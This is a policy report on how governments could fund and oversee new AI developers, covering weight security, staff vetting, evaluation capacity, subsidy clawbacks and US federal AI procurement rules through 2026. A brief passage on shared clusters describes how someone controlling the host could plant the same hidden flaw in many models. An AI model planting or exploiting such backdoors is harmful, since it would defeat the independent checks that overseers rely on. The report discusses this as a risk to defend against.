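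The main limit is staff. Testing ten entrants a year for eight months each would take about seven teams. In 2025, the military's testing teams were already understaffed and in high demand, and CISA had lost some testers after government efficiency reviews.

Threat intelligence is cheaper to share with more companies. The NSA's AI Security Center shares it with defence contractors, and CISA runs a programme open to other companies. But people interviewed by Mitch and colleagues complained that the information was sometimes irrelevant and that too many agencies were involved. One wanted fewer technical details, which companies can often find on their own, and more analysis to guide executives' decisions.

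The researchers suggest making one agency the point of contact and writing unclassified summaries of secret reports. These summaries would especially help new companies that lack cleared staff and secure rooms. They would still need to be better than the threat information companies can buy, because in a 2019 survey no more than 18% of IT staff named a government programme as their main source.

### Vetting staff

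A government can check records that a private employer cannot see. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways to do this for AI developers:

- **Full security clearance**: Investigators check the employee thoroughly and keep monitoring for new risks, but only US citizens qualify.
- **Background check without a clearance**: Officials look for particular dangers, such as links to foreign intelligence, and the company decides what to do. This could cover foreign staff but would need new legal powers.
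- **Name screening**: The company submits names, and an agency returns a pass or fail.

Name screening is the easiest security measure to provide for a small company. A similar scheme for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. Requiring security clearances would be much more restrictive, because most AI researchers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, according to IFP, and many may not be citizens. The US clearance agency also had a substantial backlog in 2025.

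All three methods can flag innocent people because of outdated records, so employees need a way to appeal. The methods may also miss someone with a clean record who sells the weights. A developer should therefore keep limiting and monitoring access even after the government has approved its staff.

### Evaluation teams and open tools

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 15 a year. That works out to £4.4 million of the current budget per system, although the institute also does other research. By comparison, the UK's maximum computing award for a startup is worth about £1.5 million.

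A funder cannot afford a full evaluation of every small recipient, so it should start with cheap tests and reserve the expensive ones for models that might be dangerous. The bar for a full evaluation should be low, because a UK institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking abilities (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

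CAISI, the US testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified facilities. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none.

The centre's future is uncertain, however. In a letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) notes that one leader lasted four days in April and the next resigned in July after three months. In November, ABC News described a "tiny" division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government has adopted "super intelligence"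 as its term for AI (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

Governments can supply tools more easily than testers. The AI Security Institute offers Inspect Scout, open-source software for analysing records of what a model did. In October, the US company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). A startup can use such tools to find problems early, but an outsider should still confirm the results before the startup releases a dangerous model.

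### An example: training on a state-run cluster

Suppose a company of 30 people wins the award of 50 million GPU-hours discussed earlier. It must train on a government cluster built to SL3 instead of a commercial cloud. Its engineers log in remotely, start training runs and read the results, but the weights stay inside the cluster. The company and the government might divide the work as follows.

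| Area | The host's duties | The developer's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guard the building, inspect new equipment and destroy old disks | Protect its own offices and laptops |
| Network | Block internet access and limit outgoing data | List the files that must leave, and explain why |
| Accounts | Enforce access limits | Decide who needs access, and report departures the same day |
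| Logging | Keep records that the developer cannot alter | Explain unusual activity |
| Insiders | Vet and monitor the cluster's technicians | Vet and monitor its own staff |
| Code and data | Scan uploads for known malicious software | Check its own code, outside software and training data |
| Evaluation | Give approved testers access inside the cluster | Fix the problems that they find |
| Release | Hold the weights until the funder agrees to their transfer | Decide whether to seek release, and answer for the consequences |

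The host takes over the $12 million of site and network work, which the developer could not have paid for with GPU-hours. The developer then has to pay only $6 million, which is 3% of a $200 million budget instead of 9%.

The risk falls less than the cost does. Suppose the original 10% chance of theft comprises 5 points from hackers, 1 from intruders on site, 3 from the company's own staff and 1 from flaws in its code. If the host removes 5 of the 6 points from hackers and intruders, a 5% chance remains, and 4 points of that come from the company's staff and code, which the host does not control. The cluster's technicians also add some risk, because they too could steal the weights.

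Mistakes are most likely where the host and the company both have to act. The host may notice an engineer copying a large file at three in the morning, but only the company knows whether she was supposed to. The contract should name someone at the company who must answer alerts within an hour, and let the host freeze the account if nobody does.

The host's protection also ends when the weights leave its facility. The company must run its model somewhere to sell access to it, and a cheaper cloud may be less secure. The host should transfer the weights only to a site that the funder has checked, or run the finished model itself. IFP has similarly suggested that a national research computer host open models free or at a subsidised price. Small developers often have too few users to justify the fixed cost of hosting.

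### Putting every entrant in one place

A shared cluster is an attractive target because a single break-in could expose every model. In the example, each developer on its own site has a 6% chance of losing its weights to hackers or insiders who break in. With ten such developers, there is a 46% chance that at least one loses its weights, and the average number of models stolen is 0.6. If all ten move to a shared cluster with a 1% chance of a break-in that takes everything, the average falls to 0.1. The shared cluster would be worse on this measure if it attracted enough attackers to raise that chance above 6%.

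Tampering is a bigger worry than theft for a programme meant to increase variety. Someone who controlled the cluster could plant the same hidden flaw in ten models that were supposed to fail independently. A fault in the host's software could also introduce a shared flaw by accident.

Using two hosts with different equipment and software would limit both problems. If each site holds five developers and has a 1% chance of a break-in, the chance of losing all ten models falls from 1% to 0.01%, provided the break-ins are independent. The cost rises from $6 million to $10 million per developer, which is less than the $12 million each would spend alone. Three hosts would cost $14 million per developer, so a small programme might need approved private data centres for some developers. Each host should also separate its users, so that someone who breaks into one developer's account cannot reach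 the others.

### Carelessness and conflicts of interest

Free protection can make a developer less careful. Suppose a hacker must get past both the host's network controls and the developer's own access controls. The developer can spend $3 million to cut the chance that its controls fail from 40% to 20%, and a theft would cost it $100 million. If the host's controls fail half the time, this spending reduces the developer's expected loss from an attack by $10 million. If the host's controls fail only 10% of the time, the reduction is $2 million, which is less than the developer would spend to get it.

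The weights are still safer than before, because a careless developer with the stronger host would lose them in 4% of attacks, compared with 10% for a careful developer with the weaker host. But if the developer stayed careful with the stronger host, the figure would be 2%. The funder should therefore keep the developer's own duties as conditions of the award, test them separately and charge the developer for any extra work its carelessness causes.

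Evaluators can become less independent if they also promote the companies they test. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models for national security risks but must also guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure US dominance of international standards. A bad report on an American company could make its other jobs harder. ABC News reported that the centre's staff were answering to the White House, which has raised concerns about its independence.

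A tester that helps fix a model may want to believe the fix worked. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister describes working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems come into wide use. This work is valuable, but a different team should do the final assessment. That team should have its own budget and leaders whom the funder cannot dismiss over a bad result. It should also publish a summary of each assessment, leaving out details that would help attackers.

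### Queues and distrust of the state

Large companies may get most of the help when testers are scarce. They have staff who deal with government every week, and their models are usually the most urgent to test. The companies in CAISI's new agreements are all large or well funded. If ten subsidised entrants each produced two models a year, those 20 models alone would be more than the roughly 15 systems a year that the UK institute has studied.

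To prevent this, the funder could reserve some testing slots for entrants and rank requests within that group by risk. It should publish the rules and waiting times so that outsiders can notice favouritism. If the public team misses a deadline, the funder could pay an approved private tester instead. Automatically letting the developer release its model would be faster, but it would create a safety risk, because models could be released untested whenever the public team was short of staff.

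Some developers may not want a government to hold their weights. In August 2026, a senior official said the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency spies on foreign targets as well as defending American networks, so a developer might worry about what else it would do with a model. Mitch and colleagues add that companies may fear exposing trade secrets and customers' data, or attracting more scrutiny if testers find a weakness.

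Technology may eventually reduce the need for trust. Confidential computing keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which could stop even the host from reading them. But as of 2025, nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training. CAISI has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Executive Gov.

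For now, a developer's protection has to come mainly from contracts. A civilian body could run the cluster under a contract that bans copying the weights or passing them to intelligence agencies, and an outside auditor could check the access logs. Government penetration testers could start by working openly alongside the company's security staff, as Mitch and colleagues suggest, before attempting a surprise attack. A developer that still refuses these services could use a private data centre and private testers, if the funder has approved both and they meet the same standard.

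## Checking compliance and recovering money

A funder cannot directly watch a developer that trains in a private data centre, and may not notice when the developer breaks a condition. Officials who do notice may still decide not to punish the company. A condition deters a developer only if the developer thinks it is likely enough to be caught and punished that a breach would be unprofitable.

### When a penalty deters

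A company that cares only about money will comply if:

saving from a breach < chance of detection × chance of enforcement × amount lost

Suppose the developer with the hypothetical $100 million award could save $10 million by skipping security work, and the funder has a 50% chance of noticing. The contract lets the funder reclaim the whole award, but officials do so for only one detected breach in ten. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $5 million, which is less than the developer would save. Even if the funder noticed every breach, the expected loss would only equal the $10 million saving, so better detection would not solve the problem.

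Suppose instead that the developer has received one of its five tranches, and officials would withhold the other $80 million in 60% of the cases they detect. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × $80 million, or $24 million, so the breach is no longer profitable.

The table shows the expected loss at each stage if the funder can use both penalties, with the same chances as before.

| Tranches received | Expected loss from withheld support | Expected loss from clawback | Total |
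|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30m | $0 | $30m |
| 1 | $24m | $1m | $25m |
| 2 | $18m | $2m | $20m |
| 3 | $12m | $3m | $15m |
| 4 | $6m | $4m | $10m |
| 5 | $0 | $5m | $5m |

Once the funder has paid the last tranche, the developer again stands to gain more from a breach than it expects to lose. The funder could hold back two tranches until after the model's release, which the developer could then spend on running the model or training the next one. When the developer decides whether to follow the release rules, its expected loss from breaking them would then still be $15 million.

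### How often governments take money back

Outside the chip industry, the longest record of clawbacks comes from US states and cities, which subsidise companies that promise to create jobs. Several sued companies that left in the 1980s and early 1990s, and many then wrote repayment terms into their contracts. *Money Back Guarantees for Taxpayers* (Mattera, Cafcas and colleagues, 2012), a report for Good Jobs First, which campaigns for stricter subsidy rules, examined 238 state programmes. It found penalties in 178, although exceptions or official discretion weakened the penalties in 84 of those. Another 41 paid only after the company had done what it promised, and the remaining 19 had little or no remedy.

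There is no national figure for how often states use these penalties. Many agencies told the researchers that they had no data or would not share it, and only 14 programmes published the names of penalised companies and the amounts.

Ohio's records are better. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Independent Accountant's Report on Applying Agreed-Upon Procedures* (2025) followed up on 92 tax-credit deals that ended between 2021 and 2023 and in which companies had missed their commitments or lacked proper records.

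| What the state did | Deals |
|---|---|
| Reclaimed money | 5 |
| Cut, shortened or ended the credit without reclaiming money | 35 |
| Accepted that the company had complied well enough, or changed the agreement | 13 |
| Took no adequate action, or could not document its reasons | 39 |

The five clawbacks totaled about $2.16 million, of which one company owed $1.5 million. Ohio reclaimed money in 5% of these cases but reduced or ended the credit in 38%. This supports the assumption that officials withhold money more readily than they reclaim it, though security conditions may differ, because a company chooses to skip security work but may miss a jobs target through bad luck. There was also less to reclaim than the table suggests. The agency told Signal Ohio that the credits depend on actual payroll, so a company that hires nobody gets nothing (*Most job creation tax credits failed to create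 Ohio jobs as promised*).

States also have trouble detecting breaches. When the Ohio auditor checked 14 recipients' annual reports against their records, four reports were wrong and two companies supplied no records. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau found in *Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation* that the state's online data misstated the number of jobs companies had created or kept, after three earlier audits had raised similar concerns. New Jersey awarded billions of dollars in tax incentives without verifying the promised jobs, according to a 2019 audit. The New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller later reviewed awards from 2022 and 2023 and found that the state had reduced or recovered $3.4 million in tax breaks (*Economic Development Authority Recovered An Additional $3 Million in Improper Tax Breaks*, 2025).

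Even a high rate of clawbacks can mislead if officials change contracts before companies break them. The Texas Enterprise Fund, which gives grants to companies that move to the state or expand there, had reclaimed money from 61 firms by late 2017. It publishes its clawbacks, but it had also amended 56 contracts without announcing the changes. Lockheed Martin had its hiring target cut from 800 jobs to 550 and accepted a grant of $4 million instead of $5.48 million. Other companies got later deadlines or permission to count jobs at their subsidiaries, and one amendment came a day before a hiring deadline.

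### Foxconn, Nokia and Dell

In 2017, Wisconsin offered the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn $2.85 billion in tax credits to invest $10 billion and create 13,000 jobs, according to FOX6's *Foxconn deal with Wisconsin lowers tax breaks to $80 million*. PBS Wisconsin's *How much smaller is the new contract between Wisconsin and Foxconn* reports that Foxconn hired too few people to qualify and the state refused to pay. But state and local governments had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on infrastructure for the project. The governor cited the need to protect that investment when he announced a new contract in 2021, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*.

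The new contract offered Foxconn up to $80 million in return for creating 1,454 jobs and investing $676 million, and let the state recover what it had paid if Foxconn defaulted. One critic told WPR that the state was putting more money into a failing deal, when it would have owed nothing under the old contract. By the end of 2024, Foxconn had created 1,242 jobs and earned $62.9 million in credits, according to WEDC (2025), the state's economic development agency. That is about $51,000 a job, compared with $219,000 in the original offer. The state avoided the original $2.85 billion bill by paying only for results, but it still bore the cost of the infrastructure. A government that builds a data centre for one AI entrant would take a similar risk.

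If officials raise a breach years later, the company can object that they raised no concerns at the time. Nokia did so over its factory in Bochum, Germany, which the state of North Rhine-Westphalia subsidised in 1998 and 1999 in return for 2,860 jobs. When Nokia announced in January 2008 that it would close the site, the state demanded €41 million back plus €19 million in interest. According to DW's *Phone Bill Due* (2008), the state argued that the factory had been 200 to 400 jobs short between 2002 and 2005. Nokia said its temporary workers made up the difference. The company also said the state and its bank had raised no concerns about Nokia's reports, according to Softpedia's *Nokia Forced to Pay*.

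*Nokia dragged over coals in Bochum settlement* reports that Nokia settled by agreeing to put €20 million and the net proceeds from selling the site into a regional development programme. The €20 million was a third of what the state had demanded. The money went to the programme instead of back to the state, which had to contribute an equal amount, according to 5G Technology World's *Nokia settles dispute over German plant closure*. In a separate dispute over a €4 million research grant, Nokia repaid €1.3 million plus interest (DW's *Phone Row*, 2008).

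North Carolina recovered much more from Dell. In 2009, five years after the state and local governments offered it a package worth up to $280 million, Dell announced that it would close its computer factory. According to Mattera and colleagues, local governments got back about $26 million and the state recovered a $1.5 million grant, but Dell kept tax credits worth an estimated $6 million. The governments recovered about 82% of these three sums. Dell could afford to repay, whereas Massachusetts expected to recover only $3 million of the $21 million in grants it had paid to Evergreen Solar, which said it could not compete with cheaper Chinese producers.

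### Why governments forgive

Companies that break their promises are often the ones that cannot repay. Rhode Island backed a video game company that went bankrupt two years later, and the state then had to seek repayment alongside the other creditors, according to The American Prospect. A new AI developer in that position would probably have spent its cash on staff and chips, and it cannot return computing time it has used. The contract should state what each GPU-hour is worth so that the funder can claim a definite sum, but this does not help if the company has no money.

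Reclaiming money can also defeat the purpose of the award. If a company is struggling, a large bill may destroy the jobs that the government paid for. In one Ohio case, officials left a tax credit unchanged because of "adverse market conditions". A government that has presented an AI startup as its national champion would have a similar reason not to bankrupt it, and would also want to avoid admitting that it made a bad choice.

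Officials also worry about scaring off other companies. When auditors recommended more checks on South Carolina's incentives, the state's commerce secretary replied that the checks would add bureaucracy and cost for little benefit. In GSA Business Report (2020), he argued that his department could not attract investors unless it seemed friendly to business. The officials who recruit companies should therefore not decide on penalties.

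Vague terms make it easier to forgive a company and harder to win a case against it. Good Jobs First's *Key Reforms* notes that officials and executives often treat promised benefits as goals instead of enforceable commitments. Companies also bargain for softer terms. The trade magazine Area Development advises them to avoid "onerous reporting obligations" and to seek credit against clawbacks for money they spend on public infrastructure. An AI contract that required "reasonable" security would invite a dispute like the one over Nokia's temporary workers.

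### South Korea's export targets

South Korea's industrial policy from the 1960s is the best-known case in which support depended on results. *Asia's Next Giant* (Amsden, 1989) describes a principle of "reciprocity", under which companies received subsidies in exchange for meeting performance standards. The government penalised poor performers and rewarded only good ones. Companies that did well in exports, research or new products received licences to expand, which often led to further growth.

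The government could do this because it controlled credit, which companies needed repeatedly. It had nationalised the banks. According to Amsden's *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), private lenders charged 15–20% after inflation, while the banks charged important borrowers about a quarter as much. A favoured company would save roughly $11–15 million a year on a $100 million loan. Foreign loans, which the government reserved for the most favoured companies, were cheaper still.

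Officials and companies negotiated the export targets, and Amsden argues that even modest targets measured performance unambiguously. She attributes the government's power over business to a capable bureaucracy and to private interests too weak to resist it. The government was also repressive, and could impose the death penalty for moving capital abroad illegally. A democratic government cannot copy all of this, but it can make future awards depend on how a company behaved under earlier ones.

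Economists disagree about how much this discipline contributed to Korea's growth. Rodrik (1995) describes an orthodox account in which exports took off because of economic reforms, stability and public investment in infrastructure and skills. *Of miracles and models* describes a related view that credits the discipline of the world market. Amsden studied more than 30 large Korean businesses over almost ten years, but case studies like this cannot show how the businesses would have performed without the targets.

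The explanations are partly compatible, because export targets let officials rely on foreign buyers to judge whether a company's cloth or steel was good. AI safety has no comparable test, since customers may buy a model even if its weights are poorly guarded. A funder must pay experts to look for problems, and a company can dispute their judgement more easily than a sales figure.

### Finding a breach before the damage is done

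Repayment comes too late if a thief has already copied the model weights, and even a full $100 million clawback would equal only a tenth of the $1 billion of harm to outsiders assumed earlier. North Rhine-Westphalia demanded its money back more than two years after Nokia's alleged shortfall ended, but copying weights may take only days. AI funders therefore need to find weak defences early enough for them to be fixed before a theft.

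Each way of checking misses something.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review before each tranche | Whether the developer has met its milestones | Breaches between reviews |
| Metered public computing | How many chips each account uses, and when | The model's abilities, and work done elsewhere |
| Cloud provider's logs | The type of work and how much computing it used | The training data, and whether a job was a safety test |
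| Independent audit | Gaps in defences, code and records | Hidden records, and changes after the visit |
| Whistleblower | Concealment, and pressure to cut corners | Anything that staff do not know or dare not report |

A funder that reviews compliance before each payment still has to rely on the developer between payments. When the support is time on a public computer, the operator can stop a suspicious training run while officials investigate.

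Private cloud companies could provide some of the same control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these companies secure the hardware, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar work against money laundering. The researchers think cloud companies could probably use bills and basic technical data to tell large training runs from ordinary use of a model, and to measure the computing power involved, without reading the customer's code.

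This would let a funder compare a developer's account of its work with its compute provider's. Suppose the developer reports one training run of 5 million GPU-hours, but the provider also records a second run of 3 million. The provider's data may not show whether the second run was a failed experiment or an undeclared model, but officials would know to ask about it. A safety evaluation would be harder to check, because the provider could confirm that a job ran but not that it tested the right model properly. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing could eventually let developers prove such details without revealing their code or data.

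A developer could avoid these checks by using several providers or its own chips. The contract should therefore require it to list all its sources of computing power and authorise each provider to share records with the funder. Some leading AI companies own data centres or have close partnerships with cloud providers. A provider may not want to report a developer it has invested in, so an outside auditor should sometimes compare the logs with the hardware.

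*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a more detailed audit for verifying a slowdown in AI development. Each company would record the GPU-hours, user and purpose of every job, and publish totals perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it said did not make its models more capable. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat, for example by using outside computing power or mislabelling research. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to deceive the auditor.

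An error of 6% in an award of 50 million GPU-hours would be 3 million hours, three times the UK's maximum award to a startup. An audit this accurate could expose a large secret training run, but safety tests usually need far less computing power, so a developer could skip them without noticeably changing the totals. The auditor would also need to read the test records and repeat some of the tests.

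Employees can report things that the logs do not record, such as an order to rerun an evaluation until the model passes. A whistleblower helped expose the problems in New Jersey's tax-break programme. But in an AI company of 30 people, managers may easily guess who spoke up, and staff who own shares lose money if the company loses its award. The contract should let employees contact the funder directly despite any confidentiality agreement and forbid retaliation. A reward could offset some of their loss. Officials should treat a tip as a reason to inspect rather than as proof, since an employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge.

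### Penalties that officials will use

Ohio's officials could reduce, shorten or end a tax credit, or reclaim past payments. An AI funder could use similar steps, choosing among them based on how serious the breach was and whether the developer concealed it.

| Breach | First response | If the developer does not fix it, or does it again |
|---|---|---|
| A late report or a small error in the logs | A warning and ten days to correct it | Reduce the next tranche |
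| A critical security fault left open past its deadline | No new training runs until a repeat test | Cut the remaining support by 20% |
| Missing logs, or weights on an unlisted server | Stop all work except security repairs, and secure the weights | End the award |
| Deliberate deception, or release despite a bad test result | End the award and reclaim past support | Bar the company from future awards |

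Smaller penalties can deter more because officials are less reluctant to use them. Cutting the remaining $80 million by 20% would cost the developer $16 million. If the funder detects half of breaches and enforces this penalty in 80% of those cases, the expected loss is $6.4 million, compared with $5 million from the rarely used full clawback. This is still less than the $10 million saving, but better monitoring could now make up the difference. If detection rose from 50% to 80%, the expected loss would reach $10.2 million.

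A mild first response also limits the harm from false alarms. Suppose a funder makes 100 checks, five of which involve a real breach. If its monitoring catches half of the breaches and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases, the funder will get two or three correct alarms and about five false ones. Ending an award after every alarm would mostly punish innocent developers. Pausing a training run for a day does much less harm and gives the developer a chance to explain.

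Mattera and colleagues recommend consistent penalties that officials cannot choose to waive. Such penalties suit a short pause, which must happen quickly and does little lasting damage. Reclaiming $100 million requires more judgement, because officials must decide whether the developer acted deliberately and can pay. An independent panel could make that decision by a fixed deadline. Commerce's later changes to its CHIPS contracts and the unannounced amendments in Texas show that officials can also relax a condition before anyone breaks it. The funder should therefore need the panel's approval to weaken the safety terms, and should publish any such change without details that would help an attacker.

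## US federal AI purchasing rules from 2023 to 2026

The US government has changed its conditions for buying AI several times since 2023. President Biden's rules mainly protected people affected by agencies' use of AI. President Trump's rules added requirements for political neutrality and a preference for American products. In March 2026, officials proposed barring models from refusing federal users' requests because of a supplier's own policies, but they withdrew the proposal three months later. Contracts are one way for a government to support new developers, so this history shows what conditions on that support can achieve and how long they last.

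### The 2023 order and the 2024 memos

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to write rules for agencies that use or buy AI. The first rules came in OMB's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10. It gave agencies until December 2024 to adopt minimum practices for uses of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, according to *OMB Issues Guidance on Responsible AI Acquisition* (Friedland, 2024). The memo also encouraged but did not require agencies to ask suppliers of generative AI for the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a system misbehave.

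The second memo, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), directed agencies to make suppliers "identify potential AI biases and mitigation strategies" and give notice before adding AI features to a product. Sellers of facial recognition were to submit their systems to NIST for testing where practicable. The memo placed no direct obligations on suppliers, who had to comply only once an agency wrote the terms into a contract.

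M-24-18 did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI used in national security systems. It also exempted most purchases for research and common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors. It therefore did not cover some of the riskiest uses of a capable model.

### What changed in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told OMB to revise M-24-18 to support American "global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB issued two new memos on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 replaced the memo on using AI, according to JD Supra. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced M-24-18 and applied to solicitations from October 2025. In the White House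 announcement (2025), the federal chief information officer blamed slow AI adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

Much of the Biden approach remained in place. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* describes a new "high-impact AI" category that covers risks to both rights and safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must provide human oversight for these uses, let affected people appeal, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements. They must also publish any waivers and the reasons for them.

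The larger change came in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order sets two main requirements for language models that agencies buy, which Harper (2026) quotes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and their developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

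| Subject | Dropped in 2025 | Kept | Added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Separate categories for risks to rights and to safety | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | Evidence of political neutrality |
| Security | A duty on leading developers to report how they protected model weights | Protection of agencies' data | Nothing specific to model weights |
| Origin | Nothing | Nothing | A preference for American-made AI |
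| Content | M-24-18's instruction on identifying bias | Attention to accuracy | A ban on favouring "ideological dogmas" |

Biden's order imposed the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, not as a purchasing rule. The duty applied to companies training the most powerful models, whether or not they sold anything to the government, and it also required them to report the results of red-team tests. Of all the requirements in these orders, it came closest to the safety conditions that a funder of a new developer would want. It ended when Trump revoked Biden's order.

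### Neutrality as a condition of payment

OMB's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implemented Trump's neutrality order and described compliance as "material to contract eligibility and payment". The law firm Baker Botts thinks OMB chose those words to expose suppliers to the False Claims Act. Under that Act, a company that knowingly bills the government while hiding an important breach can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties for each invoice. Employees can bring such cases themselves, and whistleblowers filed 1,297 in fiscal year 2025.

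Tripled damages under the False Claims Act can make a condition effective even if the government rarely wins. Suppose a supplier with a $10 million contract could save $1 million by ignoring a condition, and has a 5% chance of being caught and made to pay. If it had to repay only the contract price, its expected loss would be $500,000, so the breach would be profitable. If it had to repay three times the price, its expected loss would be $1.5 million, more than it would save. The government could enforce a safety condition on federal money under the same law, which would also give employees a financial reason to report breaches.

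Baker Botts notes, however, that the Supreme Court has called the test for materiality demanding, and that labeling a condition material is not enough to satisfy it. In one case, a court found a breach immaterial because the government had known about it and kept buying from the supplier. A funder that knows about a developer's security failure but overlooks it to keep a project going may therefore weaken its legal case against that developer.

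The Pentagon followed with its own guidance on 20 October 2026. Harper reports that the memo makes compliance with the neutrality rules mandatory and supplies three templates, for choosing what to ask, inviting bids and writing the contract. Officials can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The guidance also acknowledges that a company reselling another developer's model may know little about how it was built. A similar template for securing model weights would be equally useful, because few contracting officers could write a good clause from scratch.

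### The GSA clause, draft by draft

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the catalogues of pre-negotiated contracts through which many agencies buy software. Its AI clause went through three versions in 2026. GSA published the first, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March and gave companies 14 days to comment, then extended the deadline after they objected. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares this version with the second, a draft of 17 June that drew more than 75 comments. GSA released the final text in late September, and it took effect on 19 October.

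| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI sold to the government or used to perform a contract | Language models that process government data | Language models that the government buys and that process its data |
| Supplier's own policies | Could not justify a refusal to answer | GSA removed the ban on refusals | Give way if they conflict with the clause |
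| Origin | American systems only | "Maximize the use of" systems under US control | Exceptions for fully open models and open components |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" to be accurate and objective |
| Suspension by the government | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of taking a system out of service after termination for breach | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Supplier pays up to 25% of the order |

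The March draft gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". It also banned foreign AI components, which could have excluded a model that used open-source code written abroad. Baker Botts points out that an American model may rely on training data labelled in Kenya and chips made in Taiwan, and the draft didn't specify whether these counted as foreign components.

GSA conceded much of this in June. It limited the licence to the work in the contract and allowed incidental foreign components that posed no risk of foreign control. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA also had to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating a contract for cause.

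But the terms still had to extend to the whole supply chain, including developers with no federal contract, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. Palantir, which offers customers other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it did not control. Nvidia argued that publishers of open models would have to take on duties for data they never received. Will (2026) reports both objections in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

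Under the final clause, a subcontractor has duties only if it handles government data, and the main contractor must use "best efforts" to vet it. An AI funder should be careful about tying duties to data handling in this way. Doing so makes sense for protecting an agency's documents, but the danger from a stolen frontier model does not depend on whose data the model processes.

### What the final clause requires

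A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. The contractor must describe the change, its purpose, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found. This duty appeared in all three versions.

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that the seven-day reporting period starts when the contractor identifies the problem. Suppose a developer updates a model on 1 March and finds on 20 March that it now helps with many hacking requests it used to refuse. The developer has until 27 March to report this, and by then agencies will have been using the updated model for almost four weeks. A developer that never looked for the problem would have nothing to report. A funder should instead require developers to test each significant update and give notice before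 releasing it.

**Notice of violations.** The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It must also be able to document its compliance, for example with subcontractors' attestations. Such documents show what a supplier has promised, but an inspector would still have to check whether the supplier keeps the promise.

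**Government testing.** *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It tests the system that its employees use, and the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools. Officials could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, but nothing obliges them to. Testing the public version would also miss abilities that the safeguards hide.

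Before withdrawing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer its replacement alongside it for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version, to allow time for testing. If another company controls the withdrawal, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and seek early access to the replacement.

**Records and deletion.** For systems that act on a user's behalf, the contractor must summarise the intermediate steps that the system records. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom work, including "fine-tuned model weights". This is one of the few explicit references to weights in these purchasing rules, and its purpose is to keep government information private.

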